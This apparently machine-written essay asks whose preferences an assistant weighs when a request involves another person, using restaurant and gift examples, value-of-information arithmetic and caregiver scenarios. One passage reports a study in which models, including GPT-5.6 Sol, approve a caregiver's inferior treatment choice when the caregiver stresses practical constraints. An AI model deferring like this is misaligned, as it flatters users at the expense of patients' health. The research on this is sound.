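The user's own tastes can matter even when a request mentions someone else. Suppose Alice is choosing a restaurant for her father's birthday. Her enjoyment would be 4 for Thai food and 2 for Italian, while his would be 1 for Thai and 2 for Italian. If she is buying him a voucher, only his enjoyment matters, so Italian is better. If they are eating together and their enjoyment counts equally, Thai is better by 5 to 4. If his enjoyment counts three times as much because it is his birthday, Italian is better by 8 to 7. An assistant that had learned never to use Alice's tastes when she mentions someone else would wrongly choose Italian for the shared dinner where both count equally.

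A giver's taste can also be part of the gift. If Alice wants to give her father the novel she loved most this year, her preference determines which book to buy, even if he would have enjoyed another one more.

Parents have more authority than gift-givers because they have to decide many things for their children. If two treatments are medically sound, a parent's preference may settle which one the child gets. The caregiver study allows for this, since its judge could accept any well-established alternative to the recommended treatment. But a parent's preference does not make an ineffective medicine work. A doctor cannot ask a four-month-old what she wants, and so has to consider her interests instead. Older children's views deserve some weight, but a dislike of injections would not usually settle whether a child gets a vaccine.

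Caregivers' statements can also contain facts about what is possible. Mishra and colleagues gave some simulated caregivers a persona that shaped how they presented their concerns, such as by expressing fear or claiming to know the patient best. When the caregiver wanted the inferior option, the persona that stressed what was realistically manageable produced the most failures in every model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 65% of the time with this persona, compared with 34% when the caregiver just stated the preference. In real life, a son who works nights may be unable to give his mother a tablet at three in the morning. A good adviser would look for a treatment that he can manage and that still works, rather than approve whatever he proposed because he said he couldn't manage the alternative.

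Users may also misreport what another person wants. Alice might say that her father loves surprises because she loves them, or because he once pretended to out of politeness. The assistant can reasonably take her word when planning a birthday party. If she says that he wants to stop his heart medicine, the possible harm is greater, and her report is weaker evidence than his own words. The assistant should record who reported the preference, as with Bob's report that Alice hates mushrooms.

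### What a question would settle, and what it would cost

Asking a short question is often the best way for an assistant to find out whose tastes matter. It can ask Alice whether she will be eating with her father, to learn whether to consider her love of Thai food. It can also ask whether he likes spicy food, though she may not know.

We can estimate the value of asking what the recipient likes. Suppose Alice is sending her father a meal. Italian food is worth 2 to him, and Thai food is worth 3 if he likes it and 0 if he does not. If there is a 60% chance that he likes Thai, it is worth 1.8 on average, so an assistant that doesn't ask should choose Italian. If it asks first, it can choose Thai when he likes it and Italian when he does not, which is worth 2.6 on average. Asking therefore adds 0.6, and the assistant should ask if the trouble to Alice is less than that. If the assistant were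 already 95% sure that he likes Thai, asking would add only 0.1, and it should probably choose Thai without asking.

When the stakes are high, however, asking can be worthwhile even if the assistant is fairly sure of the answer. Suppose there is still a 95% chance that Thai food would suit him, but a 5% chance that it would make him seriously ill, which has a value of −50. Without asking, the assistant should now choose Italian, and asking is worth 0.95.

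Asking several questions before every gift suggestion would be tiresome, and a delay could be dangerous if a patient is having trouble breathing. Asking about a parent's health or wishes also collects private information about someone who may not know about the conversation. The assistant can sometimes avoid the delay by giving a provisional answer, such as an Italian restaurant that also serves something spicy, and saying what would change it.

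Asking the son what his mother wants might not settle every disagreement, even if he answers honestly. He could reveal that she has refused a treatment or left written instructions, and either could justify changing the plan. But his answer would not show that the inferior treatment works. If he says she agrees with him, the assistant still has only his word for what she wants, and it must still tell him that the treatment is bad.
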